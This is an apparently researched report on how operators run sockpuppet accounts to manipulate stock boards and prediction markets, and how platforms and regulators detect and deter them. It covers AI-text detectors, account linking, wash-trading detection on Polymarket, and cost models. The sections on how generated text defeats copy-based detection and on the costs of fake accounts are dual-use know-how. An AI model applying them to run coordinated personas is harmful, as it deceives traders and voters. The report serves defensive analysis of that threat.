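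The skeptical argument is weaker for small markets because it concerns the opinions of millions of people, while the Manifold markets in Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment had an average of 27 traders. An operator can reach all of a market's traders with one comment on its page, without needing an algorithm to spread it, and changing five minds could be enough to keep the price where the operator wants it. The same is true of a discussion thread that a limited number of UMA voters read before a vote. Trust is still an obstacle, because regulars in a small community may ignore a newcomer, but an operator can patiently build up an account there for a few dollars.

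As with microcap stocks, the small payoff limits manipulation, unless the operator wants to influence people who see the price elsewhere or a lot of money depends on a disputed resolution.

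## Detecting many accounts run by one operator

A language model can write in a different style for each of thirty fake accounts, but one operator still runs them all for the same purpose. Moderators and researchers look for signs of shared control in the wording and style of messages, links between accounts, and trades or payments. Easily generated text weakens some of these signals much more than others.

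### Repeated wording

Detecting copied messages requires only their text. A program can compare each new post with earlier ones, and a suspicious reader can paste a sentence into a search box. Copies like Jonathan Lebed's reveal a single operator because strangers rarely write the same paragraph, even when they share an opinion. Press releases and popular slogans are innocent exceptions.

Some operators still copy messages across their accounts. Cyabra, a company that sells detection software, examined posts on X about ten stocks in 2024 and 2025 and found fake profiles posting identical or nearly identical messages within the same minutes. Software that looks for such coordination will mostly find operators who are careless about hiding it, so the finding doesn't show how common copying is.

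Generated text weakens this signal because no two messages need to match. *TeleTwin* (2026), a paper on detecting influence campaigns on Telegram, reports that most methods for finding coordinated accounts rely on copied text, identical links, repeated hashtags or very close timing, and that language models now make surface signals like these easy to avoid. Duplicate messages are still as strong a sign of a single operator as they were in 1999, but their absence is now much weaker evidence that accounts are independent.

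Defenders can compare the meaning of posts instead. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026) describes FraudSquad, a system for finding fake reviews, which uses a language model to turn each text into numbers representing its content. It can pick out accounts that post at the same times and write in similar ways. But honest people often say the same thing. When a company reports good earnings, hundreds of members may write that sales beat expectations, so similar meaning is far weaker evidence of a single operator than identical sentences.

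### Writing style and AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether a language model wrote a passage. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors and one open-source model on human texts and AI versions of them. The best, Pangram, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. The Decoder reported that its error rates on short passages mostly stayed below 1 percent, though it missed 2 percent of one set of AI-written restaurant reviews. The other two commercial detectors, GPTZero and OriginalityAI, did well on longer texts but poorly on very short ones. The open-source model misclassified up to 78 percent of human text, according to a 2025 brief from BFI, a University of Chicago research institute.

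According to Chicago Booth, the university's business school, "short" here meant reviews of 80 to 130 words, and "very short" meant passages under 50 words. Many posts on a stock board would count as very short. Musser's cost estimates, for example, assumed 40 tokens per post, or roughly 30 words.

Length matters because many detectors give each token a score and average the scores. An average of a few tokens varies more than an average of many, so a short human text is more likely to land in the range that looks machine-written. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, derive a formula for this. Suppose someone chooses a threshold using texts of *N* tokens and then applies it to texts of *n* tokens. If the average human score does not change with length, then

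*share of human texts wrongly flagged* = 1 − Φ(*z* × √(*n* / *N*))

Here *z* is the number of standard deviations, at length *N*, between the average human score and the threshold, and Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. If a detector wrongly flags 1 percent of 200-token texts, *z* is about 2.33. At 50 tokens the square root is one half, so the threshold is only 1.16 standard deviations from the average human score, and the detector wrongly flags about 12 percent of texts.

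Janga and Zhan also tested three detectors that need no training, using Wikipedia articles, news and Amazon reviews. The table shows results for the best one, Binoculars. The middle column uses a single threshold, intended to flag 5 percent of human texts at 200 tokens. The last column uses a separate threshold for each length, set to flag about 5 percent of human texts.

| Length in tokens | Human texts wrongly flagged, single threshold | AI texts caught, threshold set for each length |
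|---|---|---|
| 10 | 29% | 11% |
| 50 | 17% | 22% |
| 100 | 19% | 29% |
| 200 | 7% | 59% |

Setting the threshold by length fixes the false alarms, but the detector then misses most short AI texts. Janga and Zhan recommend against making decisions about a person based only on a short-text detector. They did not test Pangram or any other commercial product, which might do much better.

Detectors are more accurate when they judge a whole account. For *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026) collected 73,521 real messages from Reddit and Telegram, including English-language finance forums, and had language models imitate the people who wrote them. They measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random AI message higher than a random human one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect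 detection.

Existing detectors scored between 0.60 and 0.70 on single messages. Detectors trained on the new data reached 0.97, but only about 0.72 on messages from real Twitter bots that were not in their training data. When the researchers averaged the scores of each account's messages, the best detector reached 0.99 on those bots. Twenty messages per account were enough to reach about 0.97. A single message provides little evidence, but errors partly cancel out over many messages, as they do over the tokens of a longer text.

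This is encouraging for stock boards and forecasting sites, where an operator may keep personas active for months to make them look established, which gives a detector more text to judge. But the Twitter bots were an easy test, since researchers had found them through messages that revealed they were bots, and the models behind them are now old. The detectors also did worse on text from the larger of the two imitating models.

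Other studies suggest that detectors perform worse in real use than in tests. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) generated 505,159 social media posts and found that detection was much less accurate when the model that wrote them was not public. Human readers had the same difficulty. *TSM-Bench* (2026), which tested detectors on the ways people use AI to edit Wikipedia, concluded that existing benchmarks probably overestimate accuracy on sites where users write the content.

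Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether one operator runs several accounts, since honest members use AI tools too. Two accounts that use the same model may have nothing else in common, because millions of people use it.

Style can sometimes identify a person who writes without AI. According to *Stylometric Summer?* (anotherpanacea, 2026), the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's Claude had identified her from 125 words of unpublished writing. She has published a great deal under her own name, so a model has plenty of text to compare with. The same ability might help a moderator notice that one person typed the messages of five accounts, but it would help little against an operator who uses a model to write all the messages.

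### Links between accounts

Accounts run by one operator may also post at the same times, repost one another, or connect from the same devices. Renault found tight clusters of accounts tweeting about microcap stocks, which included promoters, fake accounts and accounts that posted on a schedule. Scheduled posts suggest the use of software, but several promoters might use the same software, so a cluster is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a single operator.

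Site operators can see data that outsiders can't, such as the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) behind each post. *An Army of Me* (Kumar, Leskovec and colleagues, 2017) used full records from Disqus, a company that provides comment sections, for nine online communities, including CNN's and Breitbart's. The records covered 62.7 million posts by 2.9 million users, with anonymized IP addresses. The researchers counted two accounts as sockpuppets if, in at least three discussions, both had posted from the same address within 15 minutes of each other. They ignored the most heavily shared addresses, since many unrelated people can post from one office or national network.

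This produced 3,656 sockpuppets in 1,623 groups, usually of two accounts. Some were probably harmless, because the definition included people who didn't hide their second account. But about 70 percent of the groups the researchers classified used clearly different display names.

Paired accounts behaved in ways that ordinary pairs did not:

- They appeared together in an average of 6.6 comment threads, compared with 0.3 for random pairs of ordinary users.
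- They voted on each other's posts about 23 times as often, nearly always positively.
- In 30 percent of pairs, one account spoke up in support of the other, and in 10 percent one argued against the other, perhaps to draw attention or to make the opposing side look foolish.

Accounts run by the same operator had private email addresses that were more alike than their public display names, which suggests that operators take less care with details readers can't see.

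Kumar and colleagues then trained a program to recognize sockpuppets. Judging one account at a time, it reached an AUC of only 0.68 using the wording of posts, the account's activity and other members' reactions. The AUC rose to 0.91 when the program started with a known sockpuppet and had to pick which of two other accounts belonged to the same person. Activity alone gave about 0.86, so it was more useful than the accounts' writing.

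The 0.91 probably overstates how well the program would work in practice. The researchers had defined sockpuppets as accounts that post in the same discussions at about the same time, so posting together was, unsurprisingly, a good clue. They could not label operators who never shared an address, and the program may do worse on those. In the test, the program also had only two candidates to choose between. A board with 10,000 accounts has almost 50 million pairs, so a program that wrongly linked one pair in a thousand would produce about 50,000 false matches. Linking is most useful for finding the rest of a group after moderators have caught one account, because that leaves only 9,999 candidates.

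Accounts that post generated text can still be linked by a shared device or a habit of upvoting the same friend. Timing may become weaker evidence, because a person who runs two accounts by hand tends to use both in one sitting, whereas software can post at any hour. But language model agents don't necessarily behave like independent people. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that groups of them can reproduce the coordination patterns of real campaigns even when no human is directing them.

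How useful timing is as evidence also depends on the scheme. A pump and dump needs many buyers at once, so its messages have to arrive within hours of each other, whether people or language models write them. An operator trying to shift opinion on a forecasting question that stays open for a year can spread the messages out.

Detection is hardest for people outside the platforms. Trokhymovych and colleagues note that platforms are making it harder for researchers to get account data other than text, while IP addresses and device records were rarely public to begin with.

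### Trades and payments

Trading records tied Lebed and the NEI Webworld group to their messages. Even without messages, such records can show that several accounts have one owner, as in *wash trading*, where accounts under common control trade with each other to create false volume. Polymarket's international exchange is a good place to look for wash trading because wallets are free to create and a public blockchain records every trade.

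Sirolly, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, analyzed 67.7 million Polymarket trades from November 2022 to October 2025. In one example, two wallets called MAY175 and MAY176 passed the same 7,291 NO shares back and forth 90 times in half an hour, always at 98.3 cents. This created about 656,000 shares of volume, although neither wallet made any money from it.

Most cases are harder to see because the shares may pass through hundreds of wallets, and an outsider sometimes buys them along the way. The researchers therefore used a three-step method that does not search for a particular pattern. They assumed that wash traders tend to close their positions by selling what they bought, and to trade mainly with other wallets that do the same.

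**Each wallet's starting score reflects how often it closes positions.** The score is the share of the wallet's volume that comes from markets where it closed a position at least once. A wallet that always buys and waits for the outcome scores 0, and one that closes a position in every market scores 1. Many honest traders also score close to 1, including *market makers*, who earn money by constantly offering to buy and sell.

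**Adjust the score for the company the wallet keeps.** The program repeats this calculation until the scores settle, which took 12 rounds:

*new score* = ½ × *starting score* + ½ × *average score of trading partners*

The average gives more weight to partners the wallet traded with more. Two wash wallets that start at 1 and trade only with each other stay at 1. Suppose instead that a market maker starts at 1 and trades only with buy-and-hold traders, who start at 0 and have no other partners. The market maker ends at two-thirds and the traders end at one-third. Both the market maker and the wash wallets close all their positions, but only the wash wallets keep their starting score.

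For each market, the program picks a cutoff between 0.8 and 0.99 and flags a trade if both wallets score above it. Wallets above the cutoff are suspects, and the program picks the cutoff at which the smallest share of their trading is with other wallets. If that share exceeds 10 percent at every permitted cutoff, the program flags nothing in that market.

Wash trades probably accounted for 24.2 percent of all shares ever traded on the exchange. The weekly proportion peaked at nearly 60 percent in December 2024, fell below 5 percent by the following summer, and was back at about 20 percent in early October 2025. Overall, the proportion was 45 percent in sports markets and 3 percent in cryptocurrency markets. About 14 percent of wallets had most of their volume flagged as probable wash trading.

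These figures count shares, not dollars, and wash traders favored shares that cost a fraction of a cent. The program flagged 98.5 percent of the 326.5 million shares traded in a market on whether Nicolae Ciucă would win Romania's presidential election, but only $2.6 million had changed hands in that market.

Payments between wallets provide a separate check on the scores, which don't use them. The researchers found 1,028 wallets that were connected by direct transfers and whose funding traced back to a single wallet. Together these wallets had traded $407 million and lost only $511, and the program had flagged 99.9 percent of the trades among them. The program also detected groups with tens of thousands of wallets.

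But the program flagged none of the trades in one group of about 1,800 wallets that the researchers identified by other means. Registration records linked these wallets, nearly all of which had been created within the same 18 minutes.

The researchers describe the results as estimates, since nobody has a list of confirmed wash trades to compare them with. The total would be 18 percent with a fixed cutoff of 0.99 and 29 percent with 0.9. They can't tell whether the drop in mid-2025 means that traders had stopped wash trading or had changed their methods. The program found no wash trading in the two main markets on the 2024 US presidential election, because no cutoff separated suspects from ordinary traders well enough. Chaos Labs, a crypto research firm, had earlier estimated that about a third of the volume there was wash trading, according to Fortune (2024).

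Many wash traders on Polymarket expected the exchange to give crypto tokens to its most active users, and it charged no trading fees at the time, so they probably weren't trying to change the odds. The false volume can still mislead people, because they take heavy trading as a sign that many others agree with the price, and Polymarket listed the busiest markets first by default.

Generated text has no effect on this method, which doesn't use the content of messages. But the method misses the many schemes that involve no trades between accounts. An operator who promotes a stock with fifty sockpuppets can do all the trading from one brokerage account. To catch that, an investigator has to connect the account that posted with the account that sold, as the SEC did with Lebed. The method also doesn't work on forecasting sites, because they have no trades to examine.

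### Why most alarms are false

Manipulation is rare, so even an accurate detector is usually wrong when it flags a post. Suppose 0.14 percent of the posts on a board are manipulative, a rate based on moderation data from the Australian stock forum HotCopper, and a detector catches 95 percent of them but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Only about 12 percent of the posts it flags would be manipulative.

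Out of 100,000 posts, 140 are manipulative, and the detector catches 133 of them. It also flags about 999 of the 99,860 honest posts, so only about 12 percent of its roughly 1,130 flags are correct.

Catching all 140 would barely change this, but reducing false alarms would help much more. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.5 percent of honest posts, 21 percent of its alarms would be correct, and at 0.1 percent the figure would be 57 percent. In Jabarian and Imas's tests, Pangram was the only detector that could keep false alarms to 0.5 percent without losing accuracy. But it looks for AI writing, so on a board where many honest members use chatbots, it would flag them too.

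The alarms still help a moderator, who can read 1,132 posts far more easily than 100,000. But a site that automatically banned everyone the detector flagged would mostly ban innocent people. Trokhymovych and colleagues oppose using their detector for automated bans and say a human should review any punishment.

A second signal can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose the site also checks whether the flagged posts come from suspiciously linked accounts, and this check catches half of the manipulative posts and wrongly flags 1 percent of honest ones. About 67 manipulative posts and 10 honest ones would remain from the 1,132 alarms, so 87 percent of the remaining alarms would be correct. However, the site would now miss more than half of the manipulation. The calculation also optimistically assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. Excited newcomers may write alike and post at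 the same time, and both checks would then flag the same honest people.

Trades and payments are the best candidates for the second signal because they don't depend on what anyone writes. Shared devices, addresses and registration times are nearly as good, and close timing is still useful against operators in a hurry. Writing style can help when a detector has many messages from each account, but the detector has to be updated as new models appear. Searching for copied wording will mostly catch operators who don't use a language model.

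Brokers, exchanges and the companies that run the boards hold most of the signals that still work. Copied wording was the one signal ordinary readers could check, so they now have little way to tell whether thirty accounts praising a stock in thirty different ways belong to one operator.

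## Platform rules that limit fake accounts

The companies that run boards and exchanges hold most of the evidence that connects one operator's accounts, so they are mainly responsible for stopping sockpuppets. They can remove posts, make accounts harder to open, or give new accounts less weight. Manipulation is profitable when *Q* × *D*, the units sold times the gain on each, exceeds the total cost of accounts (*A* × *a*), messages (*M* × *m*), trading losses (*K*) and expected penalties (*c* × *F*). A rule helps if it reduces the gain or raises one of these costs. Language models have made messages almost free, so rules that worked by making operators write more have lost most of their effect.

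### Removing posts

The most detailed measurement of moderation on a stock board comes from HotCopper, the largest in Australia. *The Impact of Manipulation in Internet Stock Message Boards* (Delort, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2011) covers 1,083,913 messages that users posted there in 2008 about 938 companies on the Australian Securities Exchange, each with at least 50 posts.

HotCopper's moderators, some of them volunteers, replace the text of a post that breaks the rules with a note giving the time and the reason, which let the researchers count these decisions. In 2008 moderators removed the text of 14,139 posts, or 1.3 percent of all posts. The stated reason for 1,519 of them, or 0.14 percent of the total, was *ramping*, the site's word for talking a stock up or down.

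The true number of ramping posts was higher. Each post could have only one label, and moderators often filed posts with several faults under "Other", the largest category. They also missed some ramping posts. Delort and colleagues point to a post, left alone by moderators, that passed on a rumor that a plant under repair might be running again later that day. The post alone doesn't show whether its author was gossiping or ramping.

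Moderators took an average of 7.95 hours to act, and Delort and colleagues concluded that manual moderation does not protect readers. Moderators acted within two hours on 59 percent of the posts they blanked, so a minority of very slow decisions raised the average. The figures also appear to cover all blanked posts, including insults and swearing, so the delay for ramping alone could be shorter or longer. Even two hours is too slow for some schemes; NEI Webworld's price, for example, peaked about half an hour after the market opened.

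Other evidence in the study suggests that moderation did some good. Most kinds of rule-breaking were relatively common outside trading hours, but ramping was more common while the market was open. Delort and colleagues think this is because moderators would probably have caught an overnight message before anyone could act on it. Jonathan Lebed posted about Man Sang at 11:46 p.m., so a moderator who took eight hours would have blanked the messages at about 7:45 the next morning, before US markets opened. But Lebed usually posted a second round in the morning, and those messages would have stayed up for most of the trading day.

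The study couldn't determine how much money ramping made. On days when moderators found ramping, the stock's average return was positive, although it was negative across all days in the sample, which included the start of the financial crisis. Trading volume and volatility were also higher on those days. But without prices from within the day, the researchers couldn't tell whether a post came before or after the rise. Heavily traded stocks received a larger share of ramping posts than rarely traded ones, contrary to what the researchers had expected, though ramping may have caused some of that trading.

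Moderation lowers *Q* and *D* by hiding messages from potential buyers. Replacing the messages that moderators removed also used to be expensive for operators. Suppose an operator needs readers to see 600 messages, and moderators remove half of all messages before anyone reads them. The operator has to post 1,200 messages, and the extra 600 cost $600 if people write them for a dollar each, but only $6 if a language model writes them for one cent each. If moderators also closed the account behind each removed post, the operator could lose up to 600 accounts, worth $1,200 at $2 each. Closing accounts therefore matters more than it did when people wrote every message.

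It is unclear whether automated moderation has shortened delays like HotCopper's. Delort and colleagues planned to train a program to find ramping that moderators had missed. A program can check a post in seconds, but a person should review the posts it flags, because most will be innocent. The workload looks manageable. A detector that caught 95 percent of ramping posts and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the others would have flagged about 12,300 HotCopper posts in 2008 (34 a day), fewer than the moderators blanked that year.

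A board could also hide flagged posts until someone reviewed them. Ramping posts would then reach readers late or not at all, but so would about 10,800 honest posts a year. Building a detector that accurate is the harder problem. A crude message predicting a price of $20 "very soon" is easy to recognize, but a language model can make the same prediction sound like the conclusion of a careful analysis.

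### Phone codes

Requiring a phone number raises *a*, the cost of an account, but an American verification code costs only 26 cents on average. Even at the Japanese price of $4.93, verifying thirty accounts would cost about $150.

Platforms can make fake accounts slightly more expensive to verify by restricting which phone numbers they accept. According to the University of Cambridge, many reject virtual numbers, which are cheap but often carry data identifying them as a business provider's. Numbers from physical SIM cards are much harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer's.

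Governments can also act against sellers of verification codes. In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards that receive codes in bulk. By September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, sellers had stopped offering Russian codes but still sold codes for other countries. A rule in one country would therefore make little difference to a stock board or forecasting site that accepts phone numbers from anywhere.

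### Documents and names

A document check costs an operator far more than a phone code. In the earlier example, an operator with thirty accounts and a language model spent $2,566 to gain $5,000. Buying IDs at the $70 to $100 that romance scammers paid would raise the total cost to between $4,600 and $5,500, eliminating most or all of the profit. But message boards generally don't ask for documents. Exchanges do, but they are where an operator has the least use for thirty accounts.

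On an exchange, knowing a trader's name is more useful for raising *c*, the chance of getting caught. Kalshi, for example, could check Rahil Prakash's trades after his fake polls. It also bars political staffers from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens of people who tried to trade on inside information, Michigan Public reports. Polymarket's US exchange could do the same. It has hired former Justice Department and FBI officials to run enforcement and surveillance, according to Sweet, and it offers far fewer contracts than the overseas exchange.

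Investigators can see every wallet's trades on Polymarket's anonymous overseas exchange, but they need other evidence to identify its owner. A strict identity check on the US exchange doesn't stop an operator from changing the odds that newspapers quote if those odds come from the overseas exchange. The law barred Americans from the overseas exchange after 2022, but Sweet writes that they regularly found ways around the ban.

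Document checks also fail in practice. *Polymarket Bug Reportedly Let Identity Thieves Into Existing Accounts* (Torpey, 2026) summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation of Polymarket's US exchange. In February 2026, the payment processor Checkout.com warned the company that thieves had linked stolen debit cards to thousands of new accounts. The thieves placed bets with the stolen money, then tried to withdraw it to cards or accounts they controlled. At one point, Checkout.com rejected as fraudulent over 80 percent of the deposits it handled, compared with about 1 percent across the industry.

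The thieves wanted to move money, not prices, and the article does not explain how they got through the identity check. But an exchange that admits thousands of fraudulent accounts could presumably admit a few dozen sockpuppets. Fraud returned to normal levels by May, after Polymarket limited the number of debit cards per account and hired an anti-fraud contractor, though nobody can say which helped more. How well an identity check works depends on how much business a company is willing to lose by enforcing it. The Journal also reported that compliance staff remembered the chief executive telling employees to keep growing and pay a fine if regulators found out.

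Identity checks can also make stolen identities easier to get, because the companies that run them hold copies of the documents. Torpey notes that 153 million driver's licenses went on sale after a breach at one such company. In late July, people who tried to open an account with an existing customer's details, such as a stolen Social Security number, gained access to that customer's account. The flaw affected nearly 500 people, one of whom lost $5,783.51.

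Even a perfect check for fake accounts wouldn't stop a rich trader who needs only one account, or an operator who pays real people to trade or post, as Polymarket did with the students in its promotional videos. An exchange's checks also don't apply to discussion on other sites, where the fake polls spread.

Social networks have their own rules against fake accounts. X's *Authenticity* (2025) prohibits accounts that are not "legitimate, genuine and transparent" about their source and identity. The rule covers most sockpuppets, but enforcement can be too slow to stop a pump and dump, which can be over in a day. Twitter took months to suspend about a third of the suspected bots in the 2018 study of stock tweets.

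Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, which campaigns for financial reform, told NPR that prediction markets catch people only "after the fact" and that the consequences in elections are grave. An exchange can take back a fake-account operator's winnings, but voters may already have seen the manipulated odds.

### Proof of person

A *proof-of-person* scheme tries to give each person exactly one credential. A site can check that nobody has used the credential there before, ideally without learning its owner's name. Some schemes scan part of the body, such as the iris, and others ask existing members to vouch for new ones.

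An anonymous credential that worked perfectly would limit each person to one account per site. This suits forecasting sites, which need to count each person only once and have little need for names. It would do less than a document check to raise the chance or size of a penalty, because a site that bans a credential may still not know whom to report. People could also rent out their credentials, at a price that would depend on how many of them needed the money. Kalshi, Polymarket, Manifold and Metaculus don't use such credentials at sign-up, so their experience can't show how well they would work.

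### Putting money or reputation at risk

Venues that require real money are less exposed to fake accounts because influence there depends on the amount of money traded rather than the number of accounts. The main cost to someone running fake accounts is *K*, the trading loss, which cheap accounts don't affect.

A site that doesn't use money can tie an account's influence to its accuracy instead. *The influence limiter* (Resnick and Sami, 2007) describes a way to do this for recommender systems, which suggest items such as films or books based on other people's ratings. An account has to earn influence by improving the system's predictions, and it loses influence by making them worse.

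The limiter considers one user at a time. Suppose it is predicting whether Anna will like a film. Each time someone else rates the film, the program records how far the rating moved its prediction for Anna. When Anna rates the film herself, the program can check whether each rating brought the prediction closer to her opinion, and it credits or debits the rater accordingly. It then limits how far each rater can move the next prediction, so that the damage they could do is never more than the credit they have built up plus a small starting allowance:

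*largest possible damage = credit earned so far + c / n*

Here *n* is the number of fake accounts the site wants to withstand, and *c* is the total damage it is willing to accept. (This *c* is unrelated to the chance of getting caught.) Resnick and Sami's *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* states that, under mild technical assumptions, an attacker with at most *n* accounts can't do more than *c* of net damage in total across all items, even if there are few honest raters.

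A forecasting site could use the outcome of a question in place of Anna's rating, and measure damage by the increase in squared error. If it sets *n* to 1,000 and *c* to 0.1, each new account starts with an allowance of 0.0001. If a forecast is 50 percent and the event does not happen, the squared error is 0.25. A new account could raise this to at most 0.2501, by moving the forecast up a hundredth of a percentage point.

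Twenty sockpuppets could therefore move the forecast by at most 0.2 points, and 1,000 could raise it to at most 59 percent, but 7,500 could raise it to 100 percent. Phone verification for 7,500 accounts would cost about $1,950 at 26 cents per code, so a site that used the limiter would still need another way to keep the number of accounts down.

The limiter also has an advantage over giving more weight to accounts with good track records. Someone can build a good record by copying the community's median, but the limiter gives no credit for this because copying doesn't move the forecast.

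This protection also limits honest newcomers. A virologist who joins a site to answer one question about an outbreak would have almost no influence there, however much she knew. On a forecasting site, she would earn no credit until some of the questions she answered had resolved, which could take a year.

Resnick and Sami proved that the information a site loses from each honest rater grows at most in proportion to the logarithm of *n* / *c*. In the example, *n* / *c* is 10,000, and its base-10 logarithm is 4. Preparing for ten times as many fake accounts raises the logarithm to 5, so the maximum loss per honest rater rises by only about a quarter.

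They also proved that no method with the same guarantee can do much better in the worst case. A site can't tell a knowledgeable newcomer from one who guesses at random until both have rated many items, so it has to limit both. To withstand an unlimited number of fake accounts, a site would have to ignore everyone.

These are mathematical results, and the summary reports no trial on a live site. The guarantee counts only the immediate change a rating causes, so it ignores the harm done when an early forecast misleads later forecasters. It also doesn't cover comments, and it treats all questions alike. An operator could use a language model to make decent forecasts on dozens of obscure questions, then use the credit to distort the forecast on an election. The site's forecasts would be no worse in total, but few people would read the ones on obscure questions.

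### Bans on extra accounts

Most sites prohibit using extra accounts to mislead people, but they differ in what they allow and how they punish offenders. Xmarket, another prediction market site, has unusually detailed rules. Its *Account & manipulation guidelines* allows each user one extra pseudonymous account, as long as it doesn't mislead others or benefit the main account. Any other extra account has to state its connection to the main account in its name or profile. The rules prohibit using extra accounts as fake identities, trading from several accounts in one market to influence the odds, and opening accounts to change how a market resolves. The same rules apply to coordination between friends, so moderators don't have to prove that one person controlled every account.

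Manifold's moderators ban people they notice opening new accounts to transfer or gamble the free starting balance of mana, according to a frequent user who posts on the Effective Altruism Forum as "Manifold user". Manifold's *Mod Powers* lists separate bans on posting, running markets and trading. Moderators choose how long a ban lasts and are supposed to treat repeat offenders more harshly. A trading ban most hinders someone collecting free mana, while a posting ban most hinders someone planting comments.

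Manifold has also reduced what people can gain from extra accounts, an approach that works even when nobody has identified who runs them. After "Whales vs. Minnows", the market whose outcome depended on the number of traders on each side, the site began hiding markets of that kind. It also stopped counting profits from them in its ranking of top traders, the same user wrote.

Manifold's bonuses can reward people for creating fake accounts. Its FAQ offers 1,000 mana for referring a new user, and the new account receives 1,000 mana plus another 1,000 for verifying a phone number. An operator who isn't caught could therefore gain 3,000 mana from an extra account. Xmarket's rules prohibit using referral and sign-up bonuses to benefit a main account.

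Stockhouse, a stock message board, looks for members with several accounts and warns them that their internet traffic leaves a trail. When it finds duplicates, it removes all but one. It suspends every account only if the person keeps opening new ones. This is reasonable for someone who forgot a password, but someone running fake accounts would also lose only the extra accounts the first time they were caught.

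According to Metaculus' *Community Guidelines*, staff and volunteer moderators remove comments that break the rules, notify the author by email, and punish repeated misconduct.

All of these bans raise *a* by making an operator replace accounts, but only after a moderator has linked the accounts to each other. Generated personas with different styles and interests are harder to link. Maintaining thirty of them for six months costs as little as $2, so losing a few matters less to an operator than it used to.

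### Showing what a commenter owns

Some prediction markets, including Manifold, show a commenter's position next to the comment. This helps readers judge comments from honest enthusiasts and careless manipulators, because they can see when, for example, someone arguing for Yes owns 5,000 Yes shares.

Displaying commenters' holdings could make a sockpuppet more convincing. If an operator trades from one account and comments from another, the commenting account appears to own nothing, which readers may take as a sign of neutrality. The display would be more informative if it covered everything a person owned, but the site would have to know which accounts belong to that person. The problem is worse on stock boards, because members hold their shares with a broker and the board can't see them.

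### Dispute votes

UMA weights votes on disputed Polymarket outcomes by tokens, so fake accounts add no voting power, but the largest token holders have most of it. A Wall Street Journal investigation cited by The Defiant (2026) found that, in most disputes, the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes. At least 60 percent of active voters had links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one dispute in five, at least one voter had a financial stake in the outcome. If ten wallets can decide a dispute, someone planting messages needs to persuade only a few people, though these are probably experienced voters. Some may already favor the outcome the messages promote because they own contracts that would pay out on it.

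UMA limited who can propose an outcome mainly to reduce disputes in uncontentious markets, such as those on sports or crypto prices, according to The Block's *UMA’s oracle update to limit Polymarket resolution proposals to whitelisted parties*. Disputes fell in the first month, but by the time The Defiant published its article, Polymarket had had more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026, more than in all of 2025. Trading has grown so much that the share of markets in dispute may still have fallen. The limit does little for markets with vague wording, where planted arguments are most likely to matter.

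A rule against voting on one's own bets would address the conflict of interest, but on an anonymous exchange a voter could keep the contracts in a different wallet, so enforcing the rule would require identity checks. Finance Magnates' *Polymarket’s Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* explains that handing disputes to outside token holders has helped Polymarket argue that its overseas exchange is decentralized and beyond the CFTC's reach. If Polymarket checked voters' identities itself, that argument would be harder to make.

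### The defenses compared

| Defense | Effect on the profit condition | Evidence | Weakness against generated personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing posts | Lowers *Q* and *D* | HotCopper's moderators took 8 hours on average, but under 2 hours for most posts | Replacement posts are almost free |
| Phone codes | Raise *a* by cents or a few dollars | Russia's ban stopped sales of Russian codes, but not of others | Thirty personas need only thirty codes |
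| Document checks | Raise *a* and *c* | Kalshi can search trades by name, but thieves opened thousands of accounts on Polymarket's US exchange | Personas can post on sites that don't check |
| Proof of person | Limits *A* | No record on the venues discussed here | Operators could rent real people's credentials |
| Money at risk | Makes *K* the main cost | Splitting money among accounts doesn't move a price further | Planted messages may deter traders who would correct the price |
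| Influence limiter | Raises the *A* needed to move a forecast | Mathematical proof, no reported live trial | Personas can earn credit on minor questions, and comments are exempt |
| Bans on extra accounts | Raise *a* | One user's account of bans on Manifold | Varied personas are harder to link |
| Showing holdings | Lowers *Q* and *D* | Untested | A persona that owns nothing looks neutral |

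## Enforcement against online manipulation

A site can close accounts and delete posts, but only regulators and courts can impose fines or prison sentences. Their enforcement enters the profit condition as *c* × *F*, the chance of getting caught times the penalty. The SEC has pursued online stock promoters since 1998. Nearly all the public evidence on enforcement comes from SEC cases, since prediction markets have a much shorter record.

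### The SEC's sweeps

The SEC began with *sweeps*, batches of cases that it announced together for publicity. The first, in October 1998, had 23 actions against 44 people and companies. Three more followed by September 2000, the last aimed at pump and dumps. In March 2001 the agency announced a fifth, with 11 actions against 23 parties. By then it had brought more than 200 internet cases against over 750 parties, and nearly half of those cases had come in the previous 14 months, according to SEC (2001).

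Few people in the fifth sweep had hidden who they were. PinkMonkey.com, which published study aids online, issued a press release under its own name saying it could quickly win a large share of a market worth over $400 million. The company had sold $30 worth of products in 14 months. Its stock rose from $1.50 or less to $17 in two days. The founder agreed to pay a $20,000 penalty without admitting the allegations. The case closest to sockpuppetry involved a "team of experienced traders" behind three stock-picking websites. The SEC said the team was one person.

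In March 2007 the SEC suspended trading in 35 companies whose shares spammers had been promoting by email, to try to stop manipulators from selling. The agency can suspend trading in a stock for up to ten business days without knowing who sent the messages. An operator who still holds shares can't sell them during the suspension, which lowers *Q*, the number of units sold, in the profit condition.

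The SEC set up a task force on microcap fraud in 2013. In one of its cases, three men living in Israel allegedly built at least 20 stock-promotion websites, sent emails urging people to buy, and made at least $2.8 million by selling their own shares (SEC, 2015). One email suggested that $5,000 could grow to more than $250,000 in two years. Some of the stocks rose as much as 1,800 percent.

Few of the SEC's pump-and-dump cases from 2002 to 2015 involved message boards. Thomas Renault, who studied microcap promotion on Twitter, counted 150 such cases in the agency's complaints from those years. Of these, 86 percent involved over-the-counter stocks, which trade outside the major exchanges, and 10.7 percent involved message boards, which is 16 cases, or about one a year.

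### Promoters with real followers

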